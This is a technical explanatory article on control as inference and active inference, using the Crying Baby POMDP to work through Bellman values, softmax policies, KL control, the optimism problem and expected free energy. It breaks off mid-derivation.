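# Choosing actions by probabilistic inference, and inferring rewards from behaviour

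## The decision problem and the probability tools used to state it

Control as inference, from machine learning, and active inference, from theoretical neuroscience, are frameworks for describing how an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) chooses what to do. Decision theorists ordinarily ask which available action is best. Users of these frameworks instead assume that the preferred outcome occurs and ask which action the agent is probably taking. For example, someone who learns that a hungry baby will be content in an hour can infer that somebody is about to feed it. A caregiver who wants the baby to be content can use the same inference to decide to feed it.

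The frameworks differ in how the preferred outcome enters the probabilities. Control as inference adds a yes-or-no "optimality variable" whose probability rises with reward. Active inference treats preferred outcomes as expected ones and ranks the possible courses of action by a score called the expected free energy. Stating a decision problem as an inference problem is useful in practice because the many existing exact and approximate inference methods then apply to it (Levine, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*). An observer can also use the same models to infer from an agent's behaviour what it wants, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

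### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent making a series of choices whose results are partly due to chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) that scores each action in each state, and a horizon, the number of steps the agent has. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If earlier history also matters, a modeller can always satisfy this assumption by including that history in the state.

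A standard teaching problem, *Crying Baby*, has two states, hungry and sated, and three actions. The caregiver loses 10 points of reward at every step the baby is hungry, whatever the caregiver does, and the effort of acting reduces the reward further. The crying probabilities in the table apply to the baby's state after the action.

| Action | Hungry baby stays hungry | Sated baby becomes hungry | Cries if hungry | Cries if sated | Reward for effort |
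|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0% | 0% | 80% | 10% | −5 |
| Sing | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% | −0.5 |
| Ignore | 100% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |

The caregiver hears only crying or silence and cannot see hunger directly, so this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). If hunger were visible, it would be an MDP and the crying would be irrelevant. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent must act on a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given its past actions and observations. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the belief state contains all the information needed for an optimal choice. Computing the belief state and the best response to it exactly is infeasible for most problems that are not small. The agent's joint probability distribution over states, observations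 and actions is its generative model.

### Plans, policies and expected reward

A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance, such as feeding a baby at six, nine and twelve. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state (or, under partial observability, each belief state), so later actions can depend on what has happened in the meantime. Feeding the baby when it is probably hungry is a policy. Writers on active inference often use the word "policy" for a plan.

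A small example in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) shows how much better a policy can do than a fixed plan. An agent moves twice, up or down each time. If it first goes down, it receives a total reward of 20 whatever it does next. If it first goes up, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one, a second move up gives 30 and a move down gives 0; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Of the four possible plans, the two that begin with up each have an expected reward of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, and the two that begin with down each give 20, so the best plan starts with down. With a policy, the agent can go up, see where it has landed, and then choose the move that gives 30.

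Many practical planners replan after every step, which often makes up for the rigidity of a fixed plan. Replanning would not help here, because the best plan begins with down, which puts the 30 out of reach. But when every action has a single certain result, an agent that knows its starting state loses nothing by following a fixed plan, because it can foresee each later state.

These comparisons all use the ordinary standard of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward. The best policy π is the one with the highest expected total reward:

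$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation averages over chance events in the world and any randomness in the policy. For problems with no fixed end, the reward at each successive step is usually multiplied by a further factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the total finite. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

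One way to find the best policy would be to score every possible one, but there are far too many. The Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps. Write V\*(s) for the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s onwards. Then

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the value of action a in state s, usually written Q\*(s,a). It is the reward now plus the average value of the next state. With a finite horizon, the values at each step are computed from those one step later, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

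In the baby example, suppose that hunger is visible, two steps remain and there is no discounting. At the last step, feeding a hungry baby yields −15 and ignoring it yields −10. Ignoring is better because food takes effect only at the following step, and there isn't one. The hungry state is therefore worth −10 at the last step, and the sated state 0. One step earlier, feeding a hungry baby is worth −15 + 0 = −15 and ignoring it is worth −10 − 10 = −20, so the caregiver should feed it. If the baby is sated, feeding is worth −5 and ignoring is worth −1, because there is a 10% chance that the baby becomes hungry and the last step yields −10. With no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to feed the baby whenever it is hungry and otherwise ignore it. The values are then about −26.1 for the hungry state and −12.4 for the sated one.

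Under this standard, information is valuable only if it improves later decisions. In *Crying Baby*, singing does not reduce the baby's hunger, but it makes crying a more reliable sign of hunger. Singing also lowers the reward by half a point, so it is worthwhile only if the better information raises later rewards by more than that. In the partially observable problem with discount factor 0.9, the optimal policy never sings, although singing is sometimes optimal when the horizon is finite.

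### Bayes' rule, entropy and KL divergence

Bayes' rule turns the probability of an observation given a hidden state into the probability of the state given the observation:

$$p(s\mid o)=\frac{p(o\mid s)\,p(s)}{p(o)},\qquad p(o)=\sum_{s}p(o\mid s)\,p(s)$$

Here p(s) is the prior, p(s|o) is the posterior, and p(o), the overall probability of the observation, is the evidence. Suppose the caregiver has just ignored the baby, thinks it equally likely to be hungry or sated, and hears crying. The probability of hunger and crying together is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of satiety and crying together is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The evidence is their sum, 0.45, so the posterior probability of hunger is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. If the caregiver had been singing, the posterior probability of hunger would have been 1, because a sated baby never cries during a song.

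The unknown can also be an action. Suppose the caregiver thinks the baby is equally likely to be hungry or sated, and assigns equal prior probability to feeding and ignoring it. Feeding leaves the baby sated for certain, while ignoring it does so with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Given that the baby is sated at the next step, the probability that the caregiver fed it is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. This is a minimal example of choosing an action by inference, but the calculation leaves out the effort of feeding. To account for the caregiver's rewards, we have to condition on an outcome that reflects all of them.

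Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{s}p(s)\ln p(s)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable. The caregiver's even prior has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. After the crying, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, and the entropy falls to 0.349.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution q is from another, p:

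$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s}q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on their order. In the caregiver example, the divergence is 0.344 from the posterior to the prior and 0.464 from the prior to the posterior. Much of the mathematics of both frameworks consists of making some KL divergence small, and which distribution comes first can change the resulting behaviour.

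### Variational free energy

Applying Bayes' rule to the baby takes two multiplications and a sum. The sum is the trouble in larger problems, since it runs over every possible state, and a situation with thirty yes-or-no features already has more than a billion of them. *Variational* inference avoids the sum. One picks a manageable family of distributions q(s) and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. Closeness to a posterior that nobody can compute sounds like an impossible target, but there is a computable quantity that does the job, the variational free energy:

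$$F(q)=\sum_{s}q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

Only the joint probability p(o,s) appears in it, and the generative model supplies that directly. Because p(o,s) = p(s|o) p(o), the logarithm splits in two:

$$F(q)=\sum_{s}q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}-\ln p(o)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)-\ln p(o)$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, and so

$$F(q)\;\geq\;-\ln p(o)$$

The right-hand side is the surprisal of the observation, which is large when the model gave that observation a low probability. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. Equivalently, −F is a lower bound on the log evidence ln p(o), and machine-learning papers generally use this form and call it the "evidence lower bound". *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) compares the two forms. Since p(o) does not depend on q, changing q to lower F must bring q closer to the true posterior.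 *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) presents free energy minimisation as a tractable optimisation problem that replaces an intractable inference problem.

This can be checked with the crying baby example, where the surprisal of crying is −ln 0.45 = 0.799. If the caregiver keeps q at even odds instead of updating, the free energy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.40) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = 1.263. The excess of 0.464 equals the divergence from the prior to the posterior found above. Setting q to the true posterior lowers the free energy to 0.799, the minimum over all q. This free energy is computed for an observation the agent already has, whereas the expected free energy of active inference concerns future observations and is a different quantity despite its name.

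### From values to probabilities: the softmax

The Bellman equation gives each action a value, whereas inference deals in probabilities. The usual bridge between them is the softmax, also known as the Boltzmann distribution:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. When τ is near zero, the best action has almost all of the probability, and as τ becomes very large, the actions become almost equally likely. Some authors write β for 1/τ and call it the rationality parameter. Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between values.

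With two steps left and a visibly hungry baby, feeding was worth −15 and ignoring −20. If singing is left out, a softmax caregiver feeds with probability 0.993 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 5. The probability depends on how much better one action is, as well as on which is better. In Murphy's examples, at a temperature of 1, an action worth 6 is chosen over one worth 4 with probability 0.88, but an action worth 5.1 is chosen over one worth 4.9 with probability only 0.55. A cruder rule, which chooses at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the better action, selects the better action with probability 0.95 in both cases.

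This randomness lowers expected reward and is unnecessary for maximising it, since every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. At a temperature of τ = 5, the softmax caregiver's expected reward is −16.3, compared with −15 for one who always feeds. The softmax policy instead maximises expected value plus τ times the entropy of the agent's choice. On that objective, always feeding still scores −15 because its entropy is zero, while the softmax scores −13.4. The two objectives converge as the temperature falls to zero.

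We answer the forward question, from goals to actions, by fixing the agent's rewards and reading the probability of each action off the softmax. We answer the backward question, from actions to goals, by fixing the observed action and applying Bayes' rule to the same probabilities. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) does this for animated characters, and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) does it for agents in situations described in words. For example, at a temperature of 5, a caregiver who minds both the effort and the baby's hunger would feed the hungry baby with probability 0.73, while one who minds only the effort would do so with probability 0.27. An observer who starts at even odds between the two and sees one feeding should therefore put the probability that the caregiver minds the hunger too at 0.73.

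## Control as inference: assume success and infer the actions

In the baby example, inferring the action from satiety alone left out the effort of feeding. Control as inference accounts for all of the agent's rewards by conditioning instead on success at every step, an artificial event that is more probable when the agent receives more reward.

Proponents present this as a way to state decision problems as well as solve them. Usually, the probability model describes the world and the reward is a separate quantity to maximise. Levine instead treats decision making as "simply an inference problem in a particular type of graphical model". A graphical model represents a probability distribution as a network of variables that depend on one another. Once the modeller has written down the network and the inference question, the objective follows from the rules of probability.

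### Origins

Levine traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's states from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Attias applied the idea to general planning in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003), which treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and computes their posterior given that the agent reaches a goal within a specified number of steps.

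Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that someone has to pick the number of steps arbitrarily, and that the most probable action sequence need not have the highest expected reward. They rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that each could serve as the probability of a yes-or-no signal. They then assumed that the process stops at a random time T, with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, and emits the signal only at that moment. The probability of the signal is then 1 − γ times the discounted value, so the policy that makes the signal most likely also maximises the discounted value. They found this policy with expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring the hidden states and actions under the current policy and improving that policy. With exact inference, their method is effectively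 the same as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen came from control theory and gave the agent a default way of behaving, then penalized departures from it. Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework of 2010 came out of work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Levine's 2018 tutorial showed that the work of these three fits a single model, which is derived here.

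### From rewards to a policy

The model is a Markov decision process with one extra yes-or-no variable per step, the optimality variable O. Levine defines its probability as the exponential of the reward:

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(R(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The name is slightly misleading, since a second-best action can also "succeed", only less often. The exponential converts a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. The probability of succeeding at every step of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is the product of the single-step probabilities, which equals the exponential of the total reward. One extra unit of reward therefore makes success e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

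The probability of success is exp(R) and cannot exceed 1, so rewards cannot exceed 0. A reward of +2, for example, would give a probability of 7.4. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. If the task has a fixed number of steps, this lowers every trajectory's total by the same amount, so the choice between them does not change. If the agent can end the task early, the modeller must also subtract that amount for each step skipped, because otherwise the shift favours ending early. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) includes such a shift in its version of the model. Ziebart avoided the problem by treating exp(R) as a weight on each state and action, without an optimality variable. A weight can exceed 1, and the resulting policy is the same.

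Now condition on success at every step. With all actions equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s_{1:T},a_{1:T}\mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\left[p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]\exp\left(\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

A trajectory is probable if chance makes it likely and its total reward is high. To extract a policy from this, one computes *backward messages*. The message β_t(s,a) is the probability of success from step t to the end, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. At the last step it is just exp(R(s,a)), and at earlier steps

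$$\beta_t(s,a)=\exp\big(R(s,a)\big)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s')$$

where β_t(s) is the average of β_t(s,a) over the prior on actions. Bayes' rule then gives each action a probability proportional to its prior times its message. Earlier successes drop out because the model is Markov.

*Crying Baby* makes a convenient check, since its highest reward is already 0. We use the earlier two-step case with visible hunger and no singing, and divide each reward by a temperature τ = 5 before taking the exponential. At the last step with a hungry baby, success has probability exp(−15/5) = 0.050 after feeding and exp(−10/5) = 0.135 after ignoring, an average of 0.093. With a sated baby, the probabilities are 0.368 and 1, an average of 0.684. One step earlier, the message for feeding a hungry baby is 0.050 × 0.684 = 0.034, and the message for ignoring it is 0.135 × 0.093 = 0.0125. Given success,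 the caregiver fed the baby with probability 0.73, which matches the earlier softmax result.

Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. Write Q(s,a) for ln β(s,a) and V(s) for ln β(s). Dropping the constant that comes from the uniform prior, and setting the temperature back to 1,

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)\big),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

The first formula is a "soft" maximum. If one action is worth −1 and the other −20, V is almost exactly −1, as an ordinary maximum would be. If both are worth −1, V rises to −0.31 because there are two good options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that economists already knew this quantity from the theory of discrete choice as Daniel McFadden's social surplus function. When each action has one certain result, the recursion for Q is the Bellman equation with the soft maximum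 in place of the ordinary one, Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s′).

The policy does not maximise expected reward alone. In a world without chance events, the KL divergence from the trajectories that a policy produces to the posterior above is, apart from a constant, the expected sum of ln π(a|s) − R(s,a). The average of −ln π(a|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice. Making the divergence as small as possible therefore means maximising

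$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t)+\tau\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

This is the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which extends the softmax's trade-off between value and entropy to the whole trajectory. A maximum-entropy agent counts future entropy as well as reward, so it steers towards states in which it will have several good options. Applying a softmax to ordinary Bellman values, a common way of adding randomness to a learning agent, does not in general maximise this objective, because those values leave out future entropy.

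### KL control: departures from a default

A uniform prior makes every action equally natural until the rewards weigh in. Often some behaviour is more natural than the rest, such as a robot's habits from earlier training. Let π₀(a|s) be this default. The agent then maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

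This is *KL control*. At a temperature of 1, its solution is π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where π₀ also weights the sum inside V. A policy's divergence from a uniform default is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is KL control with a uniform default. Conversely, adding τ ln π₀(a|s) to the reward turns any KL control problem into a maximum-entropy one.

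Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, went further and let the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly. If the agent doesn't intervene, the system follows its passive dynamics. In Todorov's smallest example, a fair coin has a cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can bias the coin, which adds a control cost equal to the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. Leaving the coin alone has an average cost of 0.5, and ruling out heads has a control cost of ln 2, or 0.69. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

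The attraction of this set-up is computational. Write z(x) for the exponential of minus the total future cost from state x, and q(x) for the cost of being there. Then

$$z(x)=\exp\big(-q(x)\big)\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')$$

This equation contains no maximum and is linear in z, so a standard solver for linear equations finds the optimum. Todorov used it to compute shortest paths on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers. The method was about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down to whole numbers recovered every path length exactly. An ordinary problem does not have to fit the form perfectly. On a machine-repair task that Todorov converted to it, the resulting policy had a cost 0.9% higher than the best one, while a random policy's cost was 64% higher. However, the agent can bring about only events that could also have happened by chance, and the rarer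 the event, the larger the penalty for forcing it.

In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) wrote the whole cost of a trajectory distribution as one KL divergence. The best distribution is then the passive dynamics multiplied by the exponential of minus the state costs and rescaled to sum to 1, and one can try to compute it with any approximate inference method. They tested this on a block-stacking puzzle, where exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for just four blocks and six positions. On larger puzzles, belief propagation, a widely used approximation, often failed to converge, but a related method that needs more computation found a correct plan in every run. In continuous time with Gaussian noise, the scheme becomes Kappen's earlier path integral control, where the future cost is computed from an average over random uncontrolled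 paths and the KL penalty becomes a quadratic cost of control. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) derives the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy learning from the same penalty.

### The optimism problem

When actions have uncertain results, conditioning on success can favour an action with a lower expected reward. Suppose an agent must choose once between Safe, which always gives a reward of −1, and Risky, which gives 0 or −4 with equal probability. Safe is better, because the expected reward of Risky is −2. At a temperature of 1, Safe succeeds with probability exp(−1) = 0.368, and Risky succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−4) = 0.509. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability of Risky given success is 0.509/(0.509 + 0.368) = 0.58. If the agent took Risky and succeeded, the probability that its reward was 0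 is 0.98, up from 0.5 before conditioning on success.

The arithmetic is correct, and most successful gamblers were indeed lucky. The trouble is that the agent is choosing as though it would be lucky too. Murphy makes the point with a lottery: if success means winning, conditioning on success should not change anyone's belief about the draw. In the general recursion, the fault lies in the way exact conditioning handles the next state:

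$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\ln\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\exp\big(V(s')\big)$$

Because of the exponential, one very good outcome can outweigh several likely and terrible ones.

The answer 0.58 is right for Todorov's problem, where the agent can bias the coin. Raising the probability of the lucky outcome from 0.5 to 0.98 incurs a KL divergence penalty of 0.60 and leaves an expected reward of −0.07. The total, −0.67, is better than the −1 from Safe. Exact conditioning thus treats the agent as able to influence chance outcomes, which a gambler cannot do.

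Levine's repair uses variational inference to withhold that power. The approximating family contains only distributions in which chance keeps its true probabilities, q(s′|s,a) = p(s′|s,a), and the agent's policy is the only part free to vary. The transition probabilities then cancel out of the variational free energy, and what remains is minus the expected reward and the entropy of the policy. Minimising free energy therefore maximises J_soft even when the world is random. The solution satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

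$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)\big)$$

Risky is now worth its expected reward of −2, and its probability is exp(−2)/(exp(−2) + exp(−1)) = 0.27. (Todorov's coin gave the same probability because its two options also differed by 1.) Exact conditioning uses the ordinary average of the success probabilities 1 and 0.018, while the repaired version uses their geometric mean, which a single bad outcome lowers sharply.

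The two methods move in opposite directions as the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Lucky outcome, given Risky and success | Risky under exact conditioning | Risky with dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | above 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Lowering the temperature recovers ordinary reward maximisation, as intended, when the dynamics are held fixed. Under exact conditioning, it instead produces an agent that almost always gambles.

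Ziebart's maximum causal entropy leads to the same algorithm from a different starting point, which is some evidence that the repair is not ad hoc. However, the repaired policy is no longer the model's posterior. In the Safe/Risky problem, the surprisal of success is 0.824, and the lowest free energy within the restricted family is 1.380. The difference of 0.556 is the KL divergence from the repaired answer to the true posterior. Normally a user would close such a gap by allowing a richer family of distributions, but here a family that let the transitions vary would make the policy optimistic again. The good behaviour comes from a restriction that the user imposed for reasons outside the model, which is why Levine calls the result "a bit unsatisfying". The repair also loses the linear equation that made Todorov's problems easy to solve. But because the transition probabilities no longer appear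 in the objective, an agent can estimate the objective from experience without knowing them.

Rawat describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference. It is still a problem for planners that work by inference, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) discusses another remedy, adding an entropy correction to the objective.

### What the modeller has to supply

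The derivation rests on four formal assumptions.

- Rewards add up over time, and the exponential of a reward gives the probability or weight of success. Doubling every reward leaves the ordinary best policy as it was but makes a maximum-entropy policy less random.
- The agent knows the transition probabilities, or can learn what it needs about them from experience. The backward messages require an explicit model. Algorithms that estimate Q from recorded experience do not.
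- Some temperature sets the exchange rate between reward and entropy. Probability theory does not supply its value. At a temperature of 1, the repaired agent averages −1.27 in the Safe/Risky problem, against −1 for one that always plays safe.
- There is a default distribution over actions. If the default takes Risky nine times in ten, the repaired policy takes it with probability 0.77 at a temperature of 1.

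Using the exponential to define success is also a choice. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) shows that two established planning methods differ only in how they define success. Model-predictive path integral control uses the exponential of the total reward, while the cross-entropy method counts a trajectory as a success only if its reward exceeds a threshold.

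### Algorithms and current use

The best-known product of the framework is soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains neural networks to approximate the soft values and the policy. The agent stores its experience and reuses it to train a "critic" network, which learns Q from the reward received plus the soft value of the next state. An "actor" network then moves its policy towards the softmax of Q by reducing the KL divergence from the policy to that softmax. Two features do not follow from the inference view. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate, and a later version adjusts the temperature automatically to keep the entropy near a chosen target.

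Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, also from 2018, updates the agent's policy repeatedly, using the latest version as the default each time. Each round multiplies the probability of every action by exp(Q/τ) and rescales, then fits the policy network to the result while limiting how far it can move. Because the default moves, the agent does not stay at a maximum-entropy compromise. With a temperature of 1 and perfect fitting, three rounds from even odds would take the probability of Risky to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, and further rounds would bring it closer to zero.

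The fitting step can produce a bad policy because of the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. In Levine's example, actions lie on a line, with high reward at −1 and +1 and low reward at 0. A policy with a single peak, fitted to cover both good actions, centres on 0. With the order reversed, as in soft actor-critic, the policy centres on one of the good actions instead.

Murphy sees the main advantage of these methods as their ability to learn from data gathered under other policies without the high-variance corrections that such data usually require. Varied behaviour can also help, as when Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning would settle on one arbitrary direction, whereas the maximum-entropy optimum is to run in all directions equally often, which is a better starting point for later training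 on a specific route. Rawat finds the benefits clearest in robotics and continuous control. In Go and Atari games, where the simulator and the rewards are exact, the leading algorithms did not use the entropy term. Rawat also notes that a softmax policy gives some probability even to catastrophic actions, and that it spreads its randomness over all actions without targeting what the agent has yet to learn. These results support the objective of reward plus entropy more directly than they support the inference interpretation, since a designer could add an entropy bonus by hand and get the same algorithm.

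Researchers continued to build on the framework in 2025 and 2026. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) uses optimality variables in learning representations for policies that must work when conditions change. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) derives the maximum-entropy objective by variational inference and applies it to actions that last many steps. *FLAG* (2026) trains policies that turn random noise into actions, using a reweight-and-fit update like the one in maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. *Follow the Winners* (2026) combines the framework with the cross-entropy method to fine-tune models without a critic. Fine-tuning language models with a KL penalty has the same mathematical form as the framework.

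*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses inference without optimality variables. It infers the policy as a whole, giving each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. It therefore averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. If the only policies are always Safe and always Risky, Risky gets a probability of 0.27 at a temperature of 1, without any need to hold the dynamics fixed afterwards.

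## Active inference: treat preferred outcomes as expected outcomes

In active inference, a modeller writes the agent's goals into its model as predictions, rather than adding a success variable as in control as inference. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) use body temperature as an example in their paper introducing *pymdp*, a Python library for building such agents. If an agent's model gives a high probability to readings of 37 degrees, a reading of 40 has a high surprisal, and cooling down makes the observations fit the model again.

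Proponents regard this as more than a change of notation. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. Perception then reduces the mismatch between beliefs and observations by changing the beliefs, and action reduces it by changing the observations. Proponents also argue that curiosity follows from the objective, whereas designers of reinforcement learning agents usually add it as a separate bonus.

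### The free energy principle and active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced the free energy principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. He and others later extended it to any system that persists while remaining distinct from its surroundings, such as a living cell. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, lists three assumptions about such a system:

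- The system and its surroundings change through a deterministic flow plus random noise.
- The long-run probability distribution over their states stays constant, although the system is not in thermal equilibrium. The system therefore keeps returning to a limited range of states.
- A *Markov blanket* separates the inside of the system from the outside. It consists of sensory and active states, and once these are known, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones.

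So, noise aside, the internal and active states tend to move towards configurations that are more probable in the long run, and the system behaves as if it were keeping its surprisal low. To call this inference, one must also interpret the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside world. Under that interpretation, the same motion lowers variational free energy. De Vries acknowledges that the interpretation is "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

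Active inference is an account of how an agent with a generative model perceives, plans and acts. Its score for plans, the expected free energy, does not follow from the three assumptions alone. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, derives it by also restricting which parts of the system can influence which others, and by assuming that the organism's own dynamics are nearly free of noise even if its environment is noisy.

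So the claim that living things must act as if they minimised expected free energy depends on both the principle and these extra conditions. The claim that brains do so through particular neural circuits is a further hypothesis, which Da Costa and colleagues say still needs rigorous empirical tests. An engineer can build a robot that minimises expected free energy without relying on either claim. De Vries calls the derivation from physics the "high road" to active inference and the derivation from probability theory the "low road". The two derivations are independent enough that proving the principle would not show that such a robot works well, nor would the principle be refuted if the robot performed badly.

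### The agent's model and its beliefs

The standard agent has finite sets of states, observations and actions. Its generative model is a POMDP with preferences in place of rewards. The modeller specifies four parts, which Heins and colleagues label A to D. For the caregiver in *Crying Baby*, they could be as follows.

- A is the likelihood, the probability of each observation in each state. A hungry baby cries 80% of the time if the caregiver ignores it.
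- B contains the transitions, the probability of each next state after each action. Feeding always leaves the baby sated.
- C is the preference distribution. Here it gives silence a probability of 0.9 and crying a probability of 0.1.
- D contains the initial beliefs. The baby is equally likely to be hungry or sated.

Singing changes how readily a baby cries, so the state must also include the caregiver's last action. These preferences don't account for effort. To include it, the modeller would add a second kind of observation.

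After each observation, the agent updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy, which equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence from the new beliefs to the old ones, and accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the new beliefs. When the caregiver ignores the baby and hears crying, the best beliefs have a complexity of 0.3443 and an accuracy of −0.4542. The free energy is therefore 0.7985, the minimum found earlier.

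Preferences don't affect this step. Past observations are fixed and only future ones are uncertain, so C affects only the choice of plan. For example, preferring silence doesn't make a caregiver less able to conclude that the baby is hungry.

Over longer periods, the agent estimates past, present and future states separately for each plan. To keep the computation manageable, it usually approximates the states at different times as independent and updates each estimate in turn, using the estimates for neighbouring times. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that populations of neurons could carry out these updates, with average firing rates representing the probabilities.

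### Expected free energy

Future observations have not happened yet, so the agent averages over the ones it predicts. Let u be a plan, let q(s|u) be the predicted distribution of a future state under that plan, and let p_C(o,s) be a joint distribution of observations and states that includes the agent's preferences. The expected free energy of one future step is

$$G(u)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid u)}\big[\ln q(s\mid u)-\ln p_C(o,s)\big]$$

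A lower score is better, and a plan with several steps adds up their scores. The two usual forms of G come from factoring p_C(o,s) in two ways. Writing it as p(o|s) p_C(s) gives

$$G(u)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid u)\,\|\,p_C(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid u)}\big[H\big(p(o\mid s)\big)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the state. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, because what the agent sees then depends more reliably on what is there.

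Writing the joint distribution as p_C(s|o) p_C(o) instead gives

$$G(u)=-\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid u)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid u)}\big[\ln p_C(s\mid o)-\ln q(s\mid u)\big]$$

The second term is almost the expected information gain, but it contains the wrong posterior. An agent would infer p_C(s|o) only if it mistook its preferences for a forecast. Replacing this with q(s|o,u), the posterior that the agent would really hold, gives

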